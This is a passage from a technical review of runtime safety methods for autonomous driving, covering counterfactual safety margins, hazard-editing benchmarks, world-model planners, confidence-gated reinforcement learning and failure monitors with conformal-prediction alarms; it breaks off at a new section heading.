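Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, vary how badly other people drive. They take a recorded stretch of driving, give the other road users a fault of adjustable intensity λ, and rerun it. The *counterfactual safety margin* is the smallest intensity at which a crash becomes more than negligibly likely:

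λ* = the smallest λ between 0 and λ_max for which P(collision at intensity λ) > ε

A small margin means that a slight lapse by another road user would cause a crash. If no intensity in the range causes a crash, the margin is recorded as greater than λ_max.

Suppose the car and the driver behind it are both travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, when the car brakes to a stop at 5 m/s². The driver behind is looking at a phone and brakes just as hard but λ seconds later. The delay uses up 20 × λ metres of the gap, so the margin, the longest delay that avoids a collision, is 1 second. If the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead and the driver behind can still brake at 5 m/s², the margin rises to about 2.8 seconds. The margin therefore depends on how the car drives as well as on the traffic.

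Zanardi and colleagues tested five faults: aggressive driving, distraction, ignoring signs and lights, slow reflexes, and failing to see the car until it is close. An outside assessor can apply the method without access to the car's software. Replaying the car's recorded path, as though it never reacted, gives a lower bound on the margin. Calculating the best evasive manoeuvre gives an upper bound.

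The experiments used only simulated drivers, with no logs from real automated vehicles. In two sets of 100 episodes, one faster and one slower than about 12 m/s on average, the margin showed no clear trend with speed, but the crashes at the margin were more severe in the faster set. Delaying an IDM driver's observations by 0.2 seconds or hiding everything more than 10 metres away generally lowered the margin, which is how a sensible risk score should respond to a worse driver. The probability of a crash rose with fault intensity on average but not in every episode, and occasionally a very large fault avoided a crash that a smaller one had caused.

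Zanardi and colleagues built the margin to score risk for developers, insurers and regulators, not to switch controllers. Using it for switching would take a lot of computation, because testing five faults at ten intensities, with 20 random repeats of each, already requires 1,000 simulations for one moment of driving.

### Editing hazards into real camera images

The methods so far take the positions of other road users as given. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a learned planner responds to hazards in camera images. It edits a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface, into real images from nuScenes, a collection of ordinary city driving, and compares the planned path before and after the edit. The benchmark has 3,181 such before-and-after pairs, covering 21 kinds of hazard.

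The unsafe rate is the share of edited scenes in which the planned path enters the hazard area. A path that enters the area gets a clearance score of 0, and any other path gets the fraction of the required clearance that it keeps, up to 1. Of the seven planners that Luo and colleagues tested, the best had an unsafe rate of 78% and an average clearance score of 21%, while the worst had 92% and 5%.

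These rates probably overstate how often the planners would crash. Each planner had one chance to respond, whereas a car on the road plans again a moment later. The record of the car's past movement also stayed the same, so it showed no slowing before the hazard appeared. A planner with the copycat problem would do especially badly under these conditions.

Of the planners, Impromptu VLA changed its path the most, moving it about 40% further than the safest planner did, but it entered the hazard area slightly more often. A large reaction is therefore not good evidence of a safe one when estimating performance. Luo and colleagues also built an agent that describes the hazard and recommends a response to a language-based driving model. The agent raised the share of acceptable strategies from 52% to 71%, but it only gives advice and does not control the vehicle.

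### Learned world models as simulators during the drive

A car that uses a learned world model must predict other road users' behavior quickly. Many driving world models generate video through repeated refinement steps, which takes too long for use on the road. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts a coarse overhead representation of the scene instead. The system proposes 256 paths, predicts the scene two and four seconds ahead for each, and scores the results for collisions, progress, comfort and similarity to human driving. The whole process takes 18.7 milliseconds on an NVIDIA L20 processor.

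On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes, the system scored 81.0 without path evaluation, 83.2 when it judged paths from the present scene alone, and 85.6 when it also predicted the future. The benefit was much smaller when the system drove in the CARLA simulator. It completed 31.36% of 220 short routes, three more routes than the method it was built on, which completed 30%.

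Li and colleagues use the scores to choose among the system's own paths. There is no fallback, so if all 256 paths are bad, the car follows the least bad one. A gate could stop the system from driving when even the best score is low, but they did not test this, and part of the score only ranks the paths against one another.

A fast model is of little use if it cannot predict a crash. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, Vista and GEM predicted real collisions half a second ahead in 9% and 12% of scenes. NWM, whose training also included accident videos, did so in 86%. *RISE* (2026) found a similar effect. When trained without examples of hazards, its model ranked dangerous situations above safe ones about half the time, no better than chance. Training with such examples raised this to 93–96%, although the test used the same kind of constructed examples as the training.

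NWM also came close to acting as a gate. In each of 200 NAVSIM scenes, two learned policies each proposed a path, and only one path succeeded. Choosing between them with NWM's predictions gave an average score of 0.783, against 0.637 with Vista's and 0.959 for a perfect choice. In six later trials, a human drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy, and the models chose actions from the recorded images. NWM chose to brake in all 30 frames recorded after the dummy began to cross, while Vista did so in 30% of them. NWM also chose to brake in three of the 30 earlier frames, each time just before the dummy moved.

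| Method | Where it runs | Effect on the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Threat score (Jha and colleagues; Cui and colleagues) | In training and in the analysis of recordings | None directly |
| Controller trained with that score | Meant for the vehicle; tested in simulation | Overrides the learned policy |
| Safety margin (Zanardi and colleagues) | In testing, on recorded episodes | None |
| ExceptionDrive (Luo and colleagues) | In testing, on edited images | None |
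| Overhead world model (Li and colleagues) | Meant for the vehicle; tested on recordings and in simulation | Chooses among its own paths |
| NWM | Tested on recordings | Would choose among proposed paths |

### Which alternatives to include

Each of these estimates depends on which alternatives its designers include. If they include too narrow a range, the gate fails to raise some alarms that it should. A threat score based on one predicted path per driver stays low for a car that is about to swerve until the swerve begins to show in its movement. World models can have the same fault even though nobody lists their alternatives by hand, because their training recordings determine which futures they generate. Vista and GEM, for example, were trained almost entirely on drives that ended safely.

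Implausible alternatives cause false alarms. At the top of the range that Zanardi and colleagues used for unseen cars, other drivers notice the car only when it is 5 centimetres away. This is harmless in a search for the smallest dangerous fault, but a gate that switched whenever any fault in the range caused a crash would hardly ever let the policy drive. The choice of whose behaviour to change also matters. *CounterScene* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenes, first looks for the road user whose present behaviour does most to prevent a collision. Altering someone who barely interacts with the car makes that person behave unnaturally without producing a usefully dangerous scene.

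Widening the choice usually leads to more false alarms. On 50 harmless clips from the same collection as the accident videos, NWM predicted a collision in 8%, while Vista and GEM each did so in 2%. On ordinary nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. Even 1% would be a lot for a gate that checked once a second, because it would raise about 36 false alarms an hour.

Knowing how common each fault is would help with both errors. If one driver in 100 looks away for more than 1 second at the wrong moment, and one in 2,000 for more than 2.8 seconds, the gentler stop in the braking example would cut the risk of being hit from 1% to 0.05%. Zanardi and colleagues propose estimating such frequencies from insurance claims and from the behaviour that automated vehicles record around them. The figures would have to be local. Zanardi and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left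 across oncoming traffic just as the light changes to green. A simulator should include that turn in Pittsburgh, but in a city where hardly anyone makes it, including it would mostly produce false alarms.

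## Reinforcement learning that drives only where it expects to beat a conventional planner

Switching to the fallback helps only if it would do better than the learned policy in the same situation, so a gate needs to estimate how well both would perform. A group around Zhong Cao, Weitao Zhou and Diange Yang at Tsinghua University in Beijing has built gates that do this. Their learned policy drives only where a cautious estimate of its return is higher than the estimate for a conventional planner, which chooses the car's path by fixed rules.

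Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, wanted to make reliable use of a policy that was not yet well trained. They let it intervene only where the rule-based planner seemed to perform poorly and confidence in the learned policy was high. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either controller alone.

### What the return measures

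In the return that these gates estimate, later rewards count for less than earlier ones:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1

Traffic is partly random, so the same decision can lead to different returns. The *expected return* is their average. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the car takes action a in situation s and then follows a given policy.

A high expected return means good driving only if the rewards say so. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give a reward of 1 for getting through a junction and 0 for either crashing or getting stuck, with γ = 0.995. At ten decisions a second, a crossing that takes 5 seconds is then worth 0.995⁵⁰, or 0.78, and one that takes 10 seconds is worth 0.61. A policy that needs 5 seconds but crashes one time in five would score 0.62, slightly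 more than a policy that needs 10 seconds and never crashes. (They report only about ten recorded frames per training episode, so their steps may be longer than a tenth of a second and the effect smaller.)

### Scarce data, chance and the lower bound

Suppose a policy has crossed one junction 10,000 times and failed 1,000 times. Its failure rate there is about 10%, but more practice runs won't reveal whether the next crossing will fail, because that depends on chance in traffic. At another junction, the policy has crossed three times without failing. Its failure rate there could be 1% or 40%, and more data would show which. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. The average return already takes chance into account, so the gate needs a measure of how reliable that average is.

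Cao and colleagues measured confidence with the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, better known as the central limit theorem. For n recorded returns with average m and standard deviation s, it gives an approximate lower bound:

L = m − z·s/√n

With z = 1.645, the true average lies above L about 95% of the time, provided that n is large. A gate can then compare the two bounds:

use the learned policy if L_learned > L_conventional; otherwise use the conventional planner

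In the following invented example, success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

| Controller | Recorded crossings | Average return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Learned policy, early | 10 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Learned policy, later | 100 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

After ten crossings, the learned policy has a higher average than the conventional planner, but the planner still drives because ten crossings are too few to rely on. The learned policy takes over once it has maintained the same average over 100 crossings.

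The formula is unreliable for very small samples. If all ten crossings had succeeded, s would be zero and the lower bound would be 1, as if ten drives were enough to make success certain. Comparing two lower bounds also penalises a planner with few recordings, so the learned policy can be chosen merely because the planner hasn't been tested enough.

### Ten networks and a count

A car rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it can't look up a success rate for the current one. Zhou and colleagues train ten neural networks to estimate Q. Each network starts from different random values and learns from its own random selection of about 80% of the recorded experience. This is a version of the *bootstrap*, a statistical method that repeats a calculation on resampled data to see how much the answer depends on the sample. The ten estimates converge as the amount of data grows.

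Let a_L be the learned policy's action and a_C the conventional planner's. The car takes a_L only if all of these conditions hold:

average of Qᵢ(s, a_L) ≥ average of Qᵢ(s, a_C)

(number of networks with Qᵢ(s, a_L) > Qᵢ(s, a_C)) / 10 > p_min

N(s, a_L) ≥ n_min and N(s, a_C) ≥ n_min

N is the number of times training has used that action in a similar situation. An action can meet the first condition and still fail the second. Suppose five networks estimate that the learned action scores 0.5 higher than the planner's, and the other five estimate that it scores 0.1 lower. Its average advantage is 0.2, but only half the networks score it higher. That is below p_min = 0.6, so the planner drives. The method subtracts no margin from the average, and Zhou and colleagues use "performance lower bound" to mean the planner itself.

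The method, UBRL, was tested in CARLA on a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights. The conventional planner generates seven possible paths and rejects any that would hit another vehicle, based on a simple forecast such as every other car carrying on straight at a constant speed. It then picks the best remaining path for comfort and progress, or brakes if it has rejected them all. The learned policy chooses from the same kind of list. Every new path starts from the position, speed and acceleration of the previous one, which reduces the effect of frequent switching.

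UBRL's success rate over 1,000 attempts rose from 67.2% early in training to 94.8% after about 300,000 frames. It outperformed the planner throughout training, while the learned policy alone did worse than the planner until about 120,000 frames. In one recorded turn, the learned policy would have accelerated past 5 m/s in a situation with no training data. The planner took over and braked almost to a stop, another car passed, and 0.4 seconds later the learned policy resumed control and completed the turn.

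These figures don't show how often the car collides, which matters most for safety. Zhou and colleagues count both collisions and five-second standstills as failures and don't report them separately. A planner that brakes whenever it finds no clear path probably fails mostly by getting stuck, so the combined system could succeed far more often and still crash more. The tests are also too small to rule out slightly worse performance early in training, since near 67%, a difference of up to about 4 percentage points between two sets of 1,000 attempts could be due to chance.

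Disagreement among the ten networks was a weaker sign of missing data than the idea suggests. The standard deviation of their estimates was about 0.07 in a situation that training had used 431 times and about 0.13 in one it had never included, so a complete lack of data less than doubled the spread. The system seems to depend heavily on the count, N, since setting n_min to zero made it worse, while values of p_min below 0.4 made little difference. But N counts uses in training, and training can reuse a single recorded moment many times, so a count of 80 may come from only a few drives.

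### Preparing for the worst of several traffic models

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, apply the bootstrap to the behaviour of other road users. Their planner, DCP, contains several networks T₁ to Tₙ that predict how the surrounding vehicles will move, each trained on a different resample of the data. It simulates every candidate action under every network and chooses

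the action a with the largest value of minᵢ Q(s, a; Tᵢ)

The minimum is a lower bound in the ordinary sense. In familiar traffic the predictions nearly coincide, so the worst case is close to the average and the car drives briskly. In unfamiliar traffic the predictions differ more, and at least one usually puts another vehicle in the car's way, so slowing down scores best. DCP has no separate fallback, but one of its own ten actions is to brake as hard as possible.

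Zhou and colleagues tested DCP on 300 versions of a left turn in CARLA, running each version 50 times. Some versions had plenty of training data and others had little or none, which imitates the "long tail" of rare situations on real roads. They compared DCP, using five traffic models, with two planners whose level of caution is fixed: an efficient one, which maximises the average return from a single traffic model, and a conservative one, which avoids everywhere other vehicles could physically reach.

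| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average speed | Speed in long-tail cases | Speed in typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 96.57% | 4.95 m/s | 4.56 m/s | 5.25 m/s |
| Conservative | 100% | 1.02 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 2.85 m/s |
| DCP | 100% | 3.95 m/s | 1.57 m/s | 4.95 m/s |

DCP kept most of the efficient planner's speed and had none of its collisions, which is the best result in this line of work. In one version with only 17 training episodes, the efficient planner tried to squeeze past on the right and crashed, while DCP braked. The separate figures for long-tail and typical cases deserve less weight than the overall figures because the columns are inconsistent. If the overall speeds are averages over all 300 versions, the share of long-tail cases works out to 43% from the efficient planner's speeds, 89% from the conservative planner's, and 30% from DCP's.

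The car drives more cautiously when more traffic models are used. With two models, 99.2% of runs were free of collisions. With five, all of them were, and the only effect of going up to 20 was to lower the average speed to 3.19 m/s. If real traffic were like one more random draw from the process that produced the models, it would be worse than all n of them with probability 1/(n + 1), which is one in six for five models and one in 21 for 20. Five models were therefore enough for these 300 starting positions but offer little protection against traffic that nobody has recorded. The 50 repeats of each version add little evidence about such traffic. Even for new starting positions, 300 without a crash are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%.

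### Tests on a real car

Writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cao, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) claim in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* that their method, DCARL, matches or outperforms the default driving policy at every stage of training, and that more training never makes it worse. The second claim relies on the "worst confidence value", a cautious estimate like DCP's minimum. The car learns from data it collects while driving, so it needs no long training phase beforehand.

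DCARL was tested in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which was also demonstrated at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing. These tests show that the method runs in real time on a real car. Showing that it crashes no more often than the default policy takes much more driving. If the default policy crashed once every 100,000 km, say, DCARL would have to drive about 300,000 km without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe.

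### Later work: switching controllers or guiding training

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, move the lower bound from the road into training. Their method accepts an updated policy only if the lower bound on its performance is at least the estimated performance of the present one:

L(new policy) ≥ estimated return of the current policy

The method estimates the new policy's performance without driving it. It weights each recorded drive by how much more likely the new policy was to take the same actions than the policy that produced the recording. These probability ratios are multiplied across steps, so a drive's weight can become very large. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that drive gets a weight of nearly 14,000, and a few such drives can determine the result. On the road, a rule-based planner still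 takes over where it appears to perform better. Driving efficiency was 30.7% higher than with the rule-based planner alone.

In June 2025, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, used a confidence estimate to switch between two learned policies. A person supervises the first and takes the wheel when it errs, and it learns from those corrections. The second starts as a copy and then practises for reward. One network predicts the average return Q and its standard deviation σ for each policy's action. The reward-driven policy acts only if

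P(Q_reward > Q_human) = Φ((Q_reward − Q_human) / √(σ²_reward + σ²_human)) > 0.85

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With invented averages of 105 and 100 and standard deviations of 3 and 4, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84, so the human-guided policy drives although its average is lower.

The rule operates during the second stage of training, so it determines what experience the learner collects as well as which controller drives. In the MetaDrive simulator, the success rate rose from 83% after the human-guided stage to 91% at the end of training, and collisions fell from 0.31 to 0.16 per episode. The method had 176 collisions during training, while the ordinary reinforcement learning methods in the comparison had thousands. On campus roads, an unmanned vehicle trained for under three hours, then completed its training route and handled a parked car and a busy junction on a second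 route. Li and colleagues give no failure rate for these drives.

One weakness is that σ measures the spread of returns, which comes largely from chance in traffic. It stays large at a risky junction however much data the network is trained on, and it is not guaranteed to be large in a new situation. The gate may therefore block the policy where its average return is well estimated and let it drive where the estimate is poor.

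Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, published in August 2026, drop the comparison of returns altogether. Their system, SAGE, uses an ensemble of world models to compute

F = β · (predicted probability of a safety violation) + (1 − β) · (model uncertainty)

and gives control to an expert when F exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when the world models have recently predicted badly. The expert may be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy, and the learned policy then imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than its own. SAGE never estimates how well the expert would do, so it will hand over to a bad one just as readily. Its uncertainty term has the same weakness as σ. It averages the noise that each model predicts and ignores how far the models' predictions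 lie apart, which would be a better sign of scarce data.

After training, the policy drives without the expert, so the results measure what it has learned, not the effect of the gate. It was tested on 100 scenarios based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, with other cars altered to behave dangerously. It crashed in 13.2%, against 43.8% for a policy trained with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Hart and Knoll used. A small robot trained in the same way completed all 80 runs of an indoor obstacle course, while a conventional planner completed all 40 runs with fixed obstacles but only 18 of the 40 with moving ones. The robot travelled at less than half a metre per second, so its success is weak evidence about cars at road speed. Hu and colleagues say that SAGE does not guarantee absolute safety.

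### When the combined system can do worse

The claim that the combination never does worse than the conventional planner has a sound argument behind it. Zhou and colleagues train UBRL's networks to estimate the return on the assumption that the planner does all the driving after the present action. Call this Q_C, and let V_C be the return when the planner drives throughout. If the gate approves only actions for which Q_C is at least V_C, then

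V_C(s₀) ≤ Q_C(s₀, a₀) = E[r₀ + γ·V_C(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + γ·Q_C(s₁, a₁)] ≤ …

Repeating this step replaces the planner's decisions with the combined system's one at a time, and the expected return never falls. This result is the policy improvement theorem. Unlike Hart and Knoll's gate, it also accounts for the handover, because Q_C includes the effects of the planner taking over in the middle of a manoeuvre.

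The theorem assumes exact values, but the car has only estimates. If each approved action can be worse than the planner's by a small amount ε, the total loss can reach ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε for γ = 0.995. In the worst case, an error of 0.005 at every decision would turn certain success into certain failure. The total loss will usually be smaller, since some errors cancel out and a crossing of 5 to 10 seconds takes only 50 to 100 decisions. But errors are less likely to cancel because the gate looks for the action that beats the planner's in the most networks, which favours actions whose values the networks overestimate. If each of seven inferior alternatives had a 10% chance of looking better than the planner's choice, independently of the others, at least one would do so 52% of the time.

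Li and colleagues offer their own theorem bounding how far their combined policy can fall below the human-guided one, but the proof mistakenly uses an upper limit on the policy's advantage as a lower one. At the setting they used, the bound implies a guaranteed improvement that grows as the returns become more uncertain, which cannot be right. In their experiment, performance fell by 20% during the second stage of training before it recovered. It fell by 50% without the confidence rule, so the rule reduced the drop considerably but did not provide the guaranteed improvement.

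A few dozen examples are also too few to show that a policy beats a good planner. They can show that it beats a poor one, such as the conventional planner in the UBRL test, which failed about a third of the time. Even 80 separate crossings without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of 3.7%, which would be far too high on a public road. Resampling the recordings doesn't help, because if none of them contains a crash, no resample will either.

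The method also assumes that traffic behaves as it did when the car collected its data. Suppose a policy has succeeded in 400 of 400 crossings at one kind of junction, and local drivers then become so impatient that it fails half the time. After 40 more crossings and 20 failures, its recorded success rate is still 95%. The situations look the same, so the count remains high, and networks trained on the same outdated recordings will tend to make the same mistake. The gate therefore does not detect the change, and the combined system can do much worse than the planner alone. DCP also depends on old recordings, although it would at least brake if the other cars' positions and speeds were unusual.

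Neither of Zhou and colleagues' simulations changes how other drivers behave between training and testing. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing such a change when they moved SAGE to an unfamiliar route two-thirds of the way through training and added buses and emergency vehicles. The risk score and the number of takeovers rose immediately, and SAGE's success rate fell less than those of the methods it was compared with. But a new route with buses looks different to the car right away, while impatient drivers on a familiar road may look like any others until they move.

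## Predicting failure from camera images

An estimate based on a list of detected vehicles leaves out any vehicle the detector missed. In the twelve-world merge example, the only collision came from car 2, behind the gap. If the detector misses car 2, the simulator copies three cars instead of four, the nine remaining worlds contain no collision, and P_C falls from 0.083 to 0, even though the merge is just as dangerous. Threat scores have the same problem, as do estimates of return that rely on such a list.

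A fallback that relies on an object detector can also miss obstacles. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a valet-parking system whose emergency brake acts only when the object detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance. The paper proposes inferring the detector's reliability from conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed, so the estimate can fall in fog even when the detector reports an empty car park. But this proof of concept relies mainly on those conditions, so its estimate would probably not fall when the detector misses a pedestrian on a clear afternoon.

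Other methods look for signs of failure in the image itself, or in the signals inside the network that processes it.

### Images unlike the training images

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary driving, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The *reconstruction error* is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′ over all N pixel values:

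e = (1/N) · Σₚ (xₚ − x′ₚ)²

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a tool that raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of normal images should exceed it. In the paper's example, the fitted curve has a mean of about 0.038, and a 1% share gives a threshold of about 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that one odd image does not set off the alarm.

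SelfOracle was tested on three steering networks in the Udacity driving simulator, with added darkness, rain, snow and fog that were absent from the networks' training data. It predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. False alarms were much more common in the added conditions. For NVIDIA's DAVE-2 network, a threshold that caught 76% of failures produced 149 correct alarms and 304 false ones. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarms to 183 but caught only 55% of failures.

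An unusual image is not always difficult. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that SelfOracle is criticised mainly because it shares only training images with the driving network. It therefore has no information about what the network does with an image.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether unfamiliar image signals inside VAD, a learned driving planner, predict the planner's failures in ordinary city traffic. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect score is 1. Unfamiliarity scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

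### Networks that learn where a driving model fails

Developers can also train a second network on the driving model's mistakes. Daftry and colleagues did this for vision systems in 2016, and Hecker, Dai and Van Gool did it for driving in 2018. In 2020, Kuhn and colleagues predicted disengagements, the moments when automated driving stops and a person takes over, from the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects. That number still depends on the detector, so it leaves out any car the detector misses. In 2021, Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on an object detector's internal signals to flag images on which the detector performs badly. Such a classifier can learn which images are likely to contain a missed car, though it cannot locate the car.

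Advani and colleagues tested whether VAD's internal planning signals help predict when its planned path will differ from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds. A small network trained on those signals reached an AUROC of 0.868. A network that received only the car's own motion, the route command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal signals did not improve this result.

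Some of these high scores come from recognising difficult manoeuvres. The internal signals predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.910 overall, but among strongly curved paths, where most such errors occur, every predictor was close to chance. With either kind of input, the score was only about 0.70 for the failure most like a missed car, a planned path that passes within 1 metre of another road user. All of these tests used recordings, so VAD's plans never controlled a car.

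Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, published in October 2026, let the policies drive in CARLA. Their monitor gives a score ℓ to each internal element that represents another road user, the car's own plan or a piece of the road map. It then pools the n scores:

pooled score = log( (1/n) · Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ) )

If one element scores 5 and nine score 0, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the pooled score is about 2.8, so one dangerous car still raises the score noticeably. Liang and colleagues trained the monitor to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route.

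With thresholds fixed beforehand, the monitor caught 69–72% of failures on 220 new routes for three driving policies. It gave false alarms in 2.7–6.4% of ordinary moments, or roughly two to four minutes in every hour. The warnings that came in time came about 1.6 seconds before the failure on average. That is enough warning for a car braking at 8 m/s² to stop for a stationary obstacle from up to about 92 km/h, if the fallback brakes immediately.

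A simpler monitor sometimes did better than SRP. On the original test routes, a monitor that checked whether the DriveTransformer policy's successive plans and controls were consistent caught 60% of failures, while SRP caught 44% with slightly more false alarms. SRP also relied heavily on the car's own plan. When Liang and colleagues retrained it without signals from the plan and chose a new threshold, the share of failures it caught fell from 50% to 31%. Removing the signals about other road users made almost no difference. A monitor of this kind may therefore miss an undetected car when the plan looks normal. They attached no fallback, so they did not measure how many crashes the warnings could prevent.

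### A confidence score for steering

*CARIL* (Delavari, Khalil and Kwon, March 2025) builds a failure warning into the driving network. One output gives a steering value between −1 and 1. Another assigns a probability to each of 11 equal ranges on the same scale, and the highest probability is the confidence score. In the paper's illustration, the score is 95% while the car is in its lane and 47% as the car drifts out.

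| Confidence | Steering value | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | In the most probable range or next to it | None |
| At least 90% | Elsewhere | Use an average of random values from the most probable range |
| Below 50%, with probability widely spread | Any | None |
| All other cases | Any | Use an average of random values centred on the original |

The average of many random values centred on a number is almost the same as that number. The rule therefore changes the car's steering little when the second output has low confidence. It makes a large change only when the second output has high confidence and differs from the first.

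Delavari and colleagues report that path-following accuracy improved by up to 50%, based on ten runs on each of three CARLA routes. The largest deviation from the reference path fell from 11.6 to 5.7 on average, but nearly all of that came from one route with two turns. On that route, the largest deviation in the uncorrected runs had a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 36, which could come from nine runs at about 14 and one at about 130. Two other measures of deviation improved by 11% and 16%. The weather was always clear, the brakes were disabled, and the network had trained on images from the same simulated town. Delavari and colleagues mention handing control to a person when confidence is low, but did not test this.

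### A planner that always keeps a recovery plan

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, combine an alarm with a planner that prepares for the alarm to go off. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, then plans again. Their version makes two plans at every step. The nominal plan uses the position that a network estimates from camera images. The recovery plan uses only measurements that remain accurate when the network fails, such as speed.

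The planner accepts a pair of plans only if

R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T

R_{T+1} ⊆ X_R

first action of the nominal plan = first action of the recovery plan

Here R_k contains every state the vehicle could be in after k steps of the recovery plan, given any disturbance within stated limits and any position error up to a chosen bound. X contains the states that satisfy the safety constraints. X_R is the *recovery set*, in which a simple rule can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely without the camera.

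The shared first action lets the vehicle switch to the recovery plan when the position estimate fails. Suppose the estimate is good at step 10 and fails at step 11. The vehicle has just carried out the first action of the recovery plan from step 10, so it can follow the rest of that plan instead of calculating a new one from a bad estimate.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated drone that must cross a busy road. If its camera fails, the drone may land on either side but not on the road. It slows down, staying able to land on the near side, and crosses only once it has a plan for landing on the far side. With a planner that looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road. These tests used a perfect failure alarm, so they show only the planner's contribution.

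### How conformal prediction sets the alarm

The planner's safety proof requires the alarm to sound no later than the first position error that exceeds the bound. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses past cases to limit how often a prediction is wrong, which here means how often an alarm is missed.

Suppose developers have recorded the warning score at each of n failures. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). An alarm that sounds at or above the lowest recorded score misses the next failure only if that failure's score is lower than all the others, which has probability 1/(n + 1). If the alarm is set at the k-th lowest recorded score, the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1).

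| Recorded failures | Alarm threshold | Chance of missing the next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Lowest score | 10% |
| 19 | Lowest score | 5% |
| 99 | Lowest score | 1% |
| 99 | Fifth-lowest score | 5% |

With fewer than 19 failures, even the lowest recorded score gives a chance above 5%, and only an alarm that always sounds can guarantee the limit. With 19, the chance is exactly 5%. Sinha and colleagues' proof uses a slightly looser bound:

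P(missed alarm, given a failure) ≤ δ′ + 1/(n + 1)

The setting δ′ controls how readily the alarm sounds. To keep the total within a limit δ, developers set δ′ = δ − 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded failures. Runs without a failure do not count toward n. If δ′ is zero, the alarm always sounds, so a useful alarm needs n > 1/δ − 1. That means more than 19 recorded failures for a 5% limit and more than 999 for a 0.1% limit.

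The limit holds even if the warning score is useless, but the threshold then has to be so low that the alarm also sounds during most ordinary driving. A better score reduces these false alarms.

The limit also holds only on average over the sets of failures that developers might have recorded. With 20 recorded failures and the alarm threshold set at the lowest of their scores, there is about a 12% chance that the true rate of missed alarms is above 10%.

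Successive camera images resemble each other, so the ranking argument would fail if developers treated every image as a separate case. Sinha and colleagues therefore take one score from each run, at the first moment when the position error exceeds the bound. An alarm before that moment may be unnecessary, but it cannot cause the failure to be missed.

### What a fixed environment means

The full guarantee requires the recorded runs and later runs to come from the same distribution of environments. The weather may vary from run to run, as long as the mix of weather conditions stays the same. Developers must also record the failures with the same planner, using a supervisor that knows the true position and triggers the recovery plan at the right moment.

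If the mix changes, the limit becomes

δ′ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the new distribution of failures differs from the recorded one. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A TV of 0.3 would raise a 5% limit to 35%, and developers usually cannot tell in advance how large it will be. The vision network may meet conditions that were missing from its own training, but the recorded failures must include those conditions.

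Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane flight simulator. They trained the vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness to the simulation. The warning score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, as in SelfOracle, and the recovery plan was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and tested it on 900 others. The rate of missed alarms stayed within the chosen limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, though it would have left in more than 80% of the runs in which the alarm stopped it. Once the alarm has sounded, the system cannot return to normal operation.

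### Finding the images that lead to failure

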